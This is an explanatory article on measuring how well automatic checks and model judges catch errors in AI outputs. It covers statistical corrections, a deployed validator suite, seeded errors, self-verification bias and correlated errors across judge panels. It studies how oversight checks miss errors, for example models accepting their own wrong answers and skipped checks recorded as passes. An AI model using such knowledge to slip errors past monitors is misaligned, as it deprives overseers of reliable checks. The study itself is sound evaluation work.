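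Auditors can estimate accuracy more precisely with the same number of labels by dividing the outputs into groups with different error rates and sampling from each. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the confidence the model reported. With 200 labels split in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Splitting the labels equally among the groups raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to tiny groups and too few to large ones. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this method to work, since auditors use it only to form the groups.

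### If people review only what the check rejects

Many organisations already have people look at rejected outputs, so it is tempting to use those reviews as the audit. Take a hypothetical check with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 167 are wrong:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check rejects** | 117 | 83 | 200 |
| **Check accepts** | 50 | 750 | 800 |

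Reviewers who see only the 200 rejected outputs find 117 errors. They learn that 58.5% of the rejections were justified, but nothing about the other 800 outputs. On this evidence, the error rate in the batch could be anything from 11.7%, if all the accepted outputs are right, to 91.7%, if they are all wrong. The check's detection rate would look like 100%, because the reviewers know only about the errors it caught.

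Labeling a few accepted outputs doesn't solve the problem unless the auditors weight them. Suppose they also label 50 of the 800 accepted outputs and find 3 errors. Pooling all 250 labels gives a detection rate of 117 out of 120, or 97.5%, and a false alarm rate of 83 out of 130, or 64%. Both are far too high because each of the 50 represents 16 accepted outputs. With weighting, the 3 errors count as 48 and the 47 correct outputs as 752, so the detection rate is 117 out of 165, or 71%, and the false alarm rate is 83 out of 835, or 10%.

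The corrected detection rate still depends on just 3 errors. Given the sampling uncertainty in that count, the rate could be from about 47% to 88%. Most new labels should therefore go to accepted outputs, even though most of those outputs will be correct and reviewing them will be dull.

Medical statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for diagnostic tests, where doctors are more likely to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. Benchmark audits have the same limit. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for wrong reference answers in cybersecurity benchmarks by reviewing only questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. It puts the error rate among those questions between 21.3% and 26.6%, and does not extend that estimate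 to the full benchmarks.

### From the share flagged to the share wrong

Once auditors know a check's two error rates, they can use them to estimate how many outputs are wrong in a new batch that nobody has labelled. The check's rejections come from two sources: wrong outputs that it catches and right outputs that it rejects by mistake. Write $e$ for the true error rate, $d$ for the detection rate, $a$ for the false alarm rate and $f$ for the share of outputs that the check flags. Then

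$$f = d\,e + a\,(1-e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{f-a}{d-a}.$$

The second formula is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the check above flags 20% of a batch, the estimated error rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 16.7%. The raw 20% is too high because false alarms outnumber missed errors.

The raw figure can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a judge with these same error rates. The share of outputs it flags matches the share that are wrong only when that share is 25%. It would flag 13% if 5% were wrong, and only 34% if 40% were wrong. Comparing two models by their raw flag rates would therefore understate the gap between them.

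The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. Even in the example, where J is 0.6, a false alarm rate of 0.15 instead of 0.10 would cut the estimate from 16.7% to 9.1%. If a check has a J of zero, no correction is possible.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same judge error rates to two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge model had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Estimating the rates separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide, which was imprecise but not misleading. A company that changes its model therefore needs new labels to check whether the old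 correction still holds.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, uses the human labels more directly. It adjusts the check's flag rate on all the outputs by the difference between the check's verdicts and the labels in a random sample. Suppose a check flags 20% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 22%, but people find that 18% are wrong. The flag rate in the sample is 4 percentage points too high, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 outputs is 16%.

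A refined version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It starts with the 18% that people found and corrects for the sample having too many flagged outputs, 22% instead of 20%. The best weight for this check is about 0.5, so PPI++ subtracts half of the 2-point difference, which gives 17%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen when the samples are large. Applying their formulas to the example shows how much the choice matters:

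| Use of the same 200 labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ignore the check and use the labels alone | ±5.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

With Rogan-Gladen, using the verdicts on the other 9,800 outputs gives a worse estimate than ignoring them, because the labels have to be used to estimate both of the check's error rates, and dividing by J then enlarges the remaining uncertainty. Choi and colleagues found the same thing with real judges. Of 56 pairings of a judge with a model on the exam questions, only 6 would have saved any human labels, and none did on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. The total effort would be even greater,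 because this calculation leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label.

Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan-Gladen does not require the labelled outputs to have the same error rate as the new batch, provided that the check flags the same share of wrong outputs in both sets and the same share of right outputs in both. Prediction-powered inference can give a biased estimate when the error rates differ.

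The gain from PPI++ depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. With $n$ labels among $N$ outputs, the labels are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

labels without the check. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not bothering with a judge below about 0.2. The example check has a $\rho^2$ of 0.31, so 200 labels are worth about 288.

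The same formula can measure how much a structural check adds to a set of labels. In the hypothetical batch of invoices from the first section, the cross-total check caught 70% of wrong records. With that check, 200 labels would be as informative as about 490 labels without it. The ordinary schema check caught 10%, and would make 200 labels as informative as 206. If constrained decoding forces every output to fit the schema, the schema check adds nothing to the 200 labels.

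Arawjo's practical advice is to choose the labelled outputs at random, label at least 30 for each system under comparison, and never adjust the judge on the outputs used for the correction. *LUCID* (2026) tries the approach on single steps of reasoning, with expert labels for a sample and cheap ratings for every step. Arawjo also advises correcting the results however well the judge agrees with people. In simulated comparisons between systems that didn't differ, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call "almost perfect" agreement, still produced a false difference about 37% of the time. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.)

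### Thirteen checks in a working product

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) audited 13 automatic checks in a product that turns users' written requests into interactive programs, to find out which checks were good enough to block a release. Some checks read the program's source code, and others loaded the finished program, called a build, in a browser and tested how it behaved.

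Xu counted a build as broken if the product's own judge model failed it or a user reported that it didn't work. A build counted as acceptable if the judge passed it, the user published it, and nobody complained. The browser checks ran on 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds, and the source-code checks on 175 of each. A check "fires" when it reports a fault.

| Check | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds | J (95% interval) |
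|---|---|---|---|
| Script error | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28) |
| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) |
| Version pinning | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) |
| Interaction test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.02) |
| Blank frame (two versions) | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

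If 13 checks all failed to separate true outputs from false ones and their results were independent, there would still be a 49% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Xu therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only the script-error and engine-metadata checks remained significant. Version pinning and one other check had looked significant by one measure before the correction, but not after it. That other check had fired only on acceptable builds.

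The data could not distinguish the remaining nine checks from checks with a J of zero. Three never fired. Another three fired on at least 96% of both groups, and one of these, the editable-schema check, would have blocked every acceptable build in the sample. The last three fired on a minority of both groups. More data won't help a check that fires on everything, but it might reveal a small effect for these last three.

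The best check caught only about one in four broken builds. How useful its alarms are also depends on how common broken builds are. By design, 43% of the builds in the sample were broken. If 10% were broken in practice, the script-error check would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 4.3%, so most of its alarms would be false.

Xu also tried a narrower version of that check, which fired only on errors that the program failed to handle. It caught 39 broken builds instead of 63 but raised 1 false alarm instead of 15. Its J is lower, at 0.16, but if 10% of builds were broken, about 85% of its alarms would be correct. That figure depends heavily on a single false alarm, but a team that wants to block releases automatically might still prefer the narrower version.

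J gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but often one is worse than the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers scientific problems for which valid solutions are rare and experts will examine whatever passes. Rejecting a valid solution is then worse than having an expert read an invalid one, so the paper's method first limits false rejections and then filters out as many invalid solutions as it can. In citation checking, by contrast, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. *HALLMARK* uses 2% as a realistic rate of invented citations. At that rate, if a checker caught 90% of invented citations but rejected 36% of real ones, more than 19 of every 20 alarms would be false.

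### A blank screen that passes

The two blank-frame checks were meant to detect programs that showed only an empty screen. Xu could test these checks more directly because people had looked at screenshots of 239 builds and found 90 blank. The checks flagged none of the 90, which puts their detection rate below 3.3% with 95% confidence.

The detector samples the colour at a sparse grid of points and reports a blank screen only if all the colours are nearly the same. Adjusting how similar they must be probably wouldn't help much. Xu tested the average brightness of the screen, and the best cut-off caught 84% of blank builds but also flagged 66% of acceptable ones. A single number for the whole image doesn't capture what people see when they recognise a blank screen.

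These results come from one product over a short period, and Xu chose the builds for convenience instead of at random. The labels for broken and acceptable builds also depend partly on the product's own judge, so a check will appear better than it is if it looks for the same faults as the judge, and worse if it finds real faults that both the judge and the users miss. A check with a low J may still detect the fault it is named after, since that fault may have little to do with whether users get a working program. Only the blank-frame result directly tests whether a check detects its named fault, and the human labels for it come without a written procedure or a measure of how often the labelers agreed.

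### "Passed" and "did not run"

The testing software also skipped every browser check except script-error when it classified a build as unsafe to test, and it recorded the skipped checks as passes. Across four runs, it skipped them for 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones, so even a perfect version of one of these checks could have caught at most about 84% of broken builds. The runs may share some builds, but the pattern was nearly identical in each.

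A skipped check was a better sign of a broken build than the results of the checks that were skipped. In the run with 550 builds, the software skipped checks on 39 of 235 broken builds and 1 of 315 acceptable ones. Treating a skip as a rejection would alone have had a J of 0.16, about as high as the second-best check. The four checks that were skipped had Js between −0.02 and 0.02.

Counting skips as passes can also change the sign of J. The interaction test's J is −0.02 in the table but +0.02 among the builds on which it ran, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. For a stronger check, this practice could hide a real ability to detect faults.

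Xu recommends recording one of three results for each check: it fired, it ran without firing, or it did not run. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) does this for judge models. If software can't read a judge's verdict on an item, the paper marks the verdict as missing and leaves that judge out of the calculation for that item. One judge produced readable verdicts for only 54% of the items in one dataset, so the treatment of missing verdicts can affect a large part of the results.

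Treating a missing verdict as a rejection also causes errors. Jain and colleagues' judges left 9.7% of the comments without a usable verdict, often because of mismatched fields in their JSON. When at least 8 of 14 judges had to accept a comment, a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. Repairing the formatting reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error in a model's estimated quality from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

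A record should also include the reason for a rejection. In Xu's study, 32.5% of the builds that the judge model rejected had no recorded issue, so a later reviewer would have nothing to examine.

### Planting known errors

When natural errors are rare, auditors can make their own, called *seeded errors*. They take outputs they know are correct, change one fact in each without breaking the format, and count how many of the altered outputs the check rejects. They also run the originals through the check to measure its false alarm rate.

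An auditor testing checks on invoices might change the price in some records and the date in others, keeping every record valid under the schema. A check that prices add up to the invoice total would catch the price errors but miss the date errors, so its measured catch rate would depend on how many of each the auditor introduced. To predict how well the check would work on real outputs, the auditor first needs a sample of natural errors to find out how common each type is.

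Making a clean set of seeded errors takes some care. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) placed one error in each of 42 otherwise correct chains of reasoning, and people checked that each contained only the intended error. *FormalRx* (2026) seeded errors on a larger scale, in mathematical statements written in a formal language. A model turned 17,000 faithful translations into about 70,000 unfaithful ones, and the researchers discarded those that didn't compile, leaving 56,000. The compiler had therefore caught about 20% of the seeded errors, but its detection rate on the remaining 56,000 would be zero, because the researchers had already removed everything it could catch.

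Planting a few errors in an output can show that a check works, but not how often. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, planted four inconsistencies in a training exercise about a cyberattack: a reference to evidence that didn't exist, an event out of order, a question without an answer, and a changed computer address. The validator caught all four and flagged nothing in the original. Härer chose each error to test a particular rule and warns that the results don't estimate the validator's performance. The validator also didn't check whether the alert descriptions, which a language model had written, were true.

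Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy, and tested whether automatic reviewing systems detected them. Their own system detected more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims. Among real papers withdrawn because of errors, it identified a problem similar to the stated error in only 26%. All the other systems also did worse on the real errors.

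An inserted error can leave traces unrelated to its content. Human raters found that 34% of the 50 contradictions they checked didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A reviewing system could detect the awkward join without identifying the mistake. Natural errors tend to fit their surroundings better because the same misunderstanding shaped the whole passage. The comparison with withdrawn papers isn't entirely fair, because those papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match with a reviewer's comment.

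The results also depend on which model inserts the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), another set of scientific papers with inserted errors, those from GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the insertions may not be real errors, and a checker that rightly accepted them would be counted as missing errors. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds model-written bugs to programs, acknowledges that natural bugs would be more realistic but says that collecting enough of them isn't feasible.

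Auditors can at least test how closely their seeded errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cut off each of a model's faulty chains of reasoning just before the mistake and drew 10,000 artificial errors for the next step. The model's actual mistake nearly always appeared among them. This test works for short, well-defined steps, where a program can recognise an exact match. For a misread contract or an unsupported medical claim, auditors would have to compare the seeded errors with a sample of natural ones by hand.

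## Does a model miss its own errors more than another model does?

Structural checks miss many errors, so developers often add a language model that reads each output and accepts or rejects it. The easiest choice is the model that wrote the output. Its review is useful only if the model can catch errors it made while writing.

The same principle applies to any second check. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

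$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m),$$

where $m$ is the miss rate of each. With $\rho = 0.6$ that comes to 13.6%. The second checker would catch 80% of errors if it worked alone, but it catches only 32% of those that got past the first.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard and different programmers got them wrong without copying from each other. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results.

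### How much a verifier adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues at New York University tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). One language model, the solver, answered a question, and another, the verifier, judged the answer right or wrong. The study used 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions.

Their main measure is *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy before any checking. The cross-total check on the hypothetical invoices, for example, had a gain of 13 points. If $p$ is the solver's accuracy and $A$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, the definition works out to

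$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{A}.$$

Even a verifier with a high J therefore gains little if the solver is nearly always right, because $p(1-p)$ is then small.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when checking models from other families (series such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), less within their own family, and least on their own answers. The strongest models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing by checking themselves. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their relatives more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Across families, verifiers also helped less when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, as measured by converting the texts to numerical vectors and comparing those.

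This ranking may partly reflect which errors each verifier had to find. A strong model checking its own answers has few errors to find, mostly on hard questions. When it checks other families' answers, it has weaker models' errors to find, many on questions it can easily answer. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, that strong models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

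Verifiers also gained more on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Checking a solution in mathematics or logic can be easier than finding one; for example, anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules. But a model needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it.

### Six verifiers and the same wrong answers

A verifier may accept its own wrong answer because it accepts most answers, because it favours text in its own style, or because it makes the same mistake again when it considers the question. Stricter instructions might help with leniency, and rewording the answer might help with the style preference, but neither would correct a repeated mistake.

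In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured leniency separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave six small open-weight models questions about medical images from five datasets, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They accepted right answers only about 11 percentage points more often, for an average J of about 0.11.

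Leniency alone could explain this. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge each of the models' 20,394 wrong answers, without saying which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, they found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

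An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If a verifier accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.3 would mean it accepted about 78% of its own wrong answers, and a ratio of 8.5 would mean about 93%.

Leniency can't explain that gap, but a model's general preference for its own answers might. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. Verifiers accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than others' wrong ones. The preference was therefore about 7 points stronger for errors, with a 95% interval of 2 to 12. The evidence is weaker for individual models. Phi-4's preference was stronger for right answers, and when the comparison used odds instead of percentage points, no single model showed a clear difference after correction for multiple tests.

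A verifier that works out the question again will tend to reach its earlier answer and accept it, whether or not it is right. It will also reject some right answers from other models, on questions that it gets wrong itself. So even if a verifier accepts its own right answers more often than other models' right answers, style need not be the reason.

### Solving the question again

Hiding the proposed answer, so that it couldn't mislead the verifier, did not help in an experiment by Jin and colleagues. They took answers known to be wrong and had the same model solve each question again without seeing them. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. Under stricter scoring, only 8% of the new answers were correct. Solving again and comparing answers accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which was worse than asking the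 model for a verdict.

Larger models can also repeat themselves. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with their own earlier output. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. A result from only ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence that it is right.

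Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model something narrower to look for. Their method, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the verifier has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "fluid in the left lung", the new one might be "fluid in the right lung".
2. The model turns the difference into a neutral question, such as which side the fluid is on. It doesn't see the image at this step.
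3. In a fresh conversation, it looks at the image and records what it observes. It sees neither answer.
4. It reads the two answers in random order and picks the one that the recorded observation supports. If that isn't the accepted answer, the acceptance is withdrawn.

The lung example is only an illustration. Averaged over the five datasets, MirageCheck cut the false acceptance rate from about 73% to 40% and doubled J from 0.11 to 0.22. But the published averages imply that it also rejected more right answers, about 38% compared with about 16% for ordinary verification. J didn't improve on MedXpert-QA, the dataset where it started lowest.

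A separate experiment suggests why a narrow question helps. Five of the models judged statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. The share of correct verdicts rose from 48% to 57% when the models received the coordinate that settled the question, but receiving the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant, didn't help.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

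The evidence that models prefer their own style is weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five tended to choose the model's text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

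Žatuchin then tested whether each model chose its own text more often than the other models chose it. After adjusting for each writer's overall popularity and each chooser's general preference for model-written text, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of 5 points. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Žatuchin runs a company whose business depends partly on the answer, but the counts are public.

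The same analysis gave a very different result on an older experiment, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The extra preference for a model's own passage was about 15 points. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains what the model already believes, while a product description mostly restates facts the model was given. The contrast in results fits shared beliefs better than shared style, but the evidence from four models is thin, and they favoured passages by other models in the same family almost as strongly.

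*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to reject corrections to their own drafts. Four mid-range models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as answering in capital letters. A program confirmed that each draft failed and that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family then each accepted or rejected the edit. Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to another model's. The interval for the difference, −12.9 to +2.7 percentage points, includes zero.

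The comparison is rough because the outside models varied widely in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of edits. It also tests something easier than finding an error, because the edit showed the model that wrote the text what was wrong. A model could pass this test and still overlook all its mistakes when nobody pointed them out.

Another objection is that a judge's preference for its own answers may be justified. A 2025 study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, cited in Žatuchin's literature review, found that strong judges on verifiable tasks mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. If a judge is right 90% of the time and a rival 60%, independently, then the judge is the correct one in six out of seven cases where only one of them is right. It is then sensible for the judge to favour itself, and a raw count of how often it does so would exaggerate its bias.

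Despite this argument, self-checking would still fail in the remaining one case in seven, where the judge is wrong and chooses its own error, and those are the cases a check is meant to catch. The argument doesn't apply to the medical study, since its main comparison used only wrong answers.

Style does seem to matter somewhat when judges compare whole pieces of writing. In another study cited by the same review, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. A third study tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

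### Mistakes that different models share

Multiple-choice questions remove style from the comparison, because the answer is only a letter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

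Models from the same company made the same errors slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This bias can occur even if the judge has no preference for a model's writing style.

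A third is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong options mislead almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than estimated.

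Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would share errors. They measured similarity by compressing the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts, because two texts compress better together if they share patterns. The excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning showed no such trend. The relation between compression similarity and shared errors is modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controls), but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks.

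### Nine judges, about two votes

Some developers take a majority vote from a panel of models. Correlated errors limit panels just as they limit test suites, and the same formula gives the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. People disagreed strongly on a third of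 the items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

The panel scored 72.0% on that dataset and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Picking the best judge is hard in practice, because it changed from one dataset to the next and Kohli could identify it only by using the reference answers. However, *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, combined 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel outperformed every one of them.

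Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had model judges pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a known answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for two checkers, two such judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

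A judge model from another company doesn't necessarily make different mistakes from the model it checks. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, however, the correlation was 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Lu and colleagues found that using a judge from a different family helped, but they tested only open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, so their result may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

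The most independent judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues were small open-weight models. Their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the strong models, but they were right only 66% of the time. Adjusting the same formula for unequal miss rates gives an estimate that a strong and a weak judge would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, a lower share than for two strong judges. But the weak judge would wrongly object to about 30% of pairs, compared with 3% for a second strong judge, so someone would have to settle far more disputes.

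Eleven judges, some strong and some weak, were worth 3.8 independent votes, twice as many as the six strong judges alone. But their majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a panel of the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was right on 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the eleven-judge panel was ahead by 71.3% to 68.0%.

### Tests from the model that wrote the code

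Coding agents often write a function and its tests in one session, and then report that the tests pass. Suppose the request is that orders over $100 get 10% off:

```python
def price(total):
    return total * 0.9 if total >= 100 else total

def test_price():
    assert price(50) == 50
    assert price(100) == 90
    assert price(200) == 180
```

An order of exactly $100 shouldn't get the discount. The model treated "over" as "at least" in the function and again in the second test, so all three tests pass, and a correct version of the function would fail the second one.

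There is less evidence on how often this happens than on model judges. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared faulty solutions to problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, by which tests each one passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern of passes and failures, and solutions from the same model were even more alike. People's faulty solutions varied much more. Sampling one model several times therefore tends to repeat the same bug.

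Zhang and colleagues also had models write tests. Tests pooled from several models exposed a wider range of errors than tests from any one of them. But the models wrote only the inputs, and an official solution supplied the expected outputs, because most expected outputs written by models are wrong. The discount example couldn't have arisen in this setup, so the experiment probably understates the risk in ordinary use.

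DeepSeek-V3 became better at judging its own solutions on the hardest problems, while its judgments of people's solutions got worse as difficulty rose. This seems to favour self-checking, but most of its solutions to the hardest problems were wrong, so a model that marked its own solutions wrong by default would score well without finding any bugs.

The models wrote considerably better tests when they were shown a person's correct solution, especially on hard problems. A developer asking a model for new code usually has no such solution, but can write down a few expected results, such as the price of a $100 order, before the model writes anything.

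## How much does it matter whether the developer or an outsider writes and runs the check?

A developer can make a check more independent by using a different model, running the check through separate code, asking somebody else to write it, or leaving it to an organisation that gains nothing from a good result. All of these are called "independent validation", but each removes a different kind of error.

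### Separate code, separate authors, separate incentives

Suppose a German supplier's invoice lists two machines at 1.200 and 1.300 euros, for a total of 2.500. In German notation the dot separates thousands, but the program that reads the invoice treats it as a decimal point and records 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5. The developer's validator rereads the amounts on the invoice and compares them with the record. Because it calls the same conversion function, it gets the same three numbers and accepts the record.

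A validator with its own conversion code could catch a bug that reads "1.250" on a German invoice as 1.25 instead of 1,250. But if one programmer wrote both versions and believes that a dot always marks a decimal, both will contain the mistake. An accountant from Munich probably wouldn't make it, because Germans use the dot to separate thousands. Neither new code nor a new author helps if the company tests its product on ten customers' invoices and publishes only the best result.

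| What is separate | Error it can remove | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The execution path | A bug in shared code | The same misunderstanding, written twice |
| The author | A misunderstanding of the task | A mistake in the instructions that both authors follow |
| The incentives | Selective reporting | An honest mistake |

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a real case involving DRSS, a research pipeline whose generator and validator shared helper functions and assumptions, so the same error could appear in both. The pipeline produced a ledger that supported 60 points, a certificate marked as failed, and a report of a 100-point "Gold Path", yet every automated test passed. Liu lists other causes too, including tests that never opened the final report together with the rest of the package.

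Liu's remedy is a validator that recomputes the verdict from the ledger and the scoring policy, without calling the generator's decision code. Given 60 points, it would compute "fail" and block the report. Liu calls this a separate execution path and does not claim that it is equivalent to a check by a separate author or organisation. The evidence comes from Liu's own three systems, and Liu has not yet compared the validator with simpler checks.

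A separate organisation doesn't guarantee separate mistakes either. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, or train their own models on the same public data, and so miss the same errors. Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and checker:

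$$R = \frac{\text{share of the builder's own errors that the checker misses}}{\text{share of errors from elsewhere that it misses}}$$

If a checker misses 20% of errors from elsewhere but 40% of the builder's, the ratio R is 2, and twice as many of the builder's errors get through as would if the checker and builder erred independently. Ghanem would plant the comparison errors, which could mislead because planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. A checker might then have a ratio of 2 with every builder. Natural errors from several other builders would make a fairer comparison.

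Ghanem also warns that a mistake in the specification will pass every check based on it. If a shop's written rule gives a discount on orders of $100 or more when the owner meant only those over $100, the developer and an outside tester will both follow the rule and agree with each other, so someone has to ask the owner to find the mistake.

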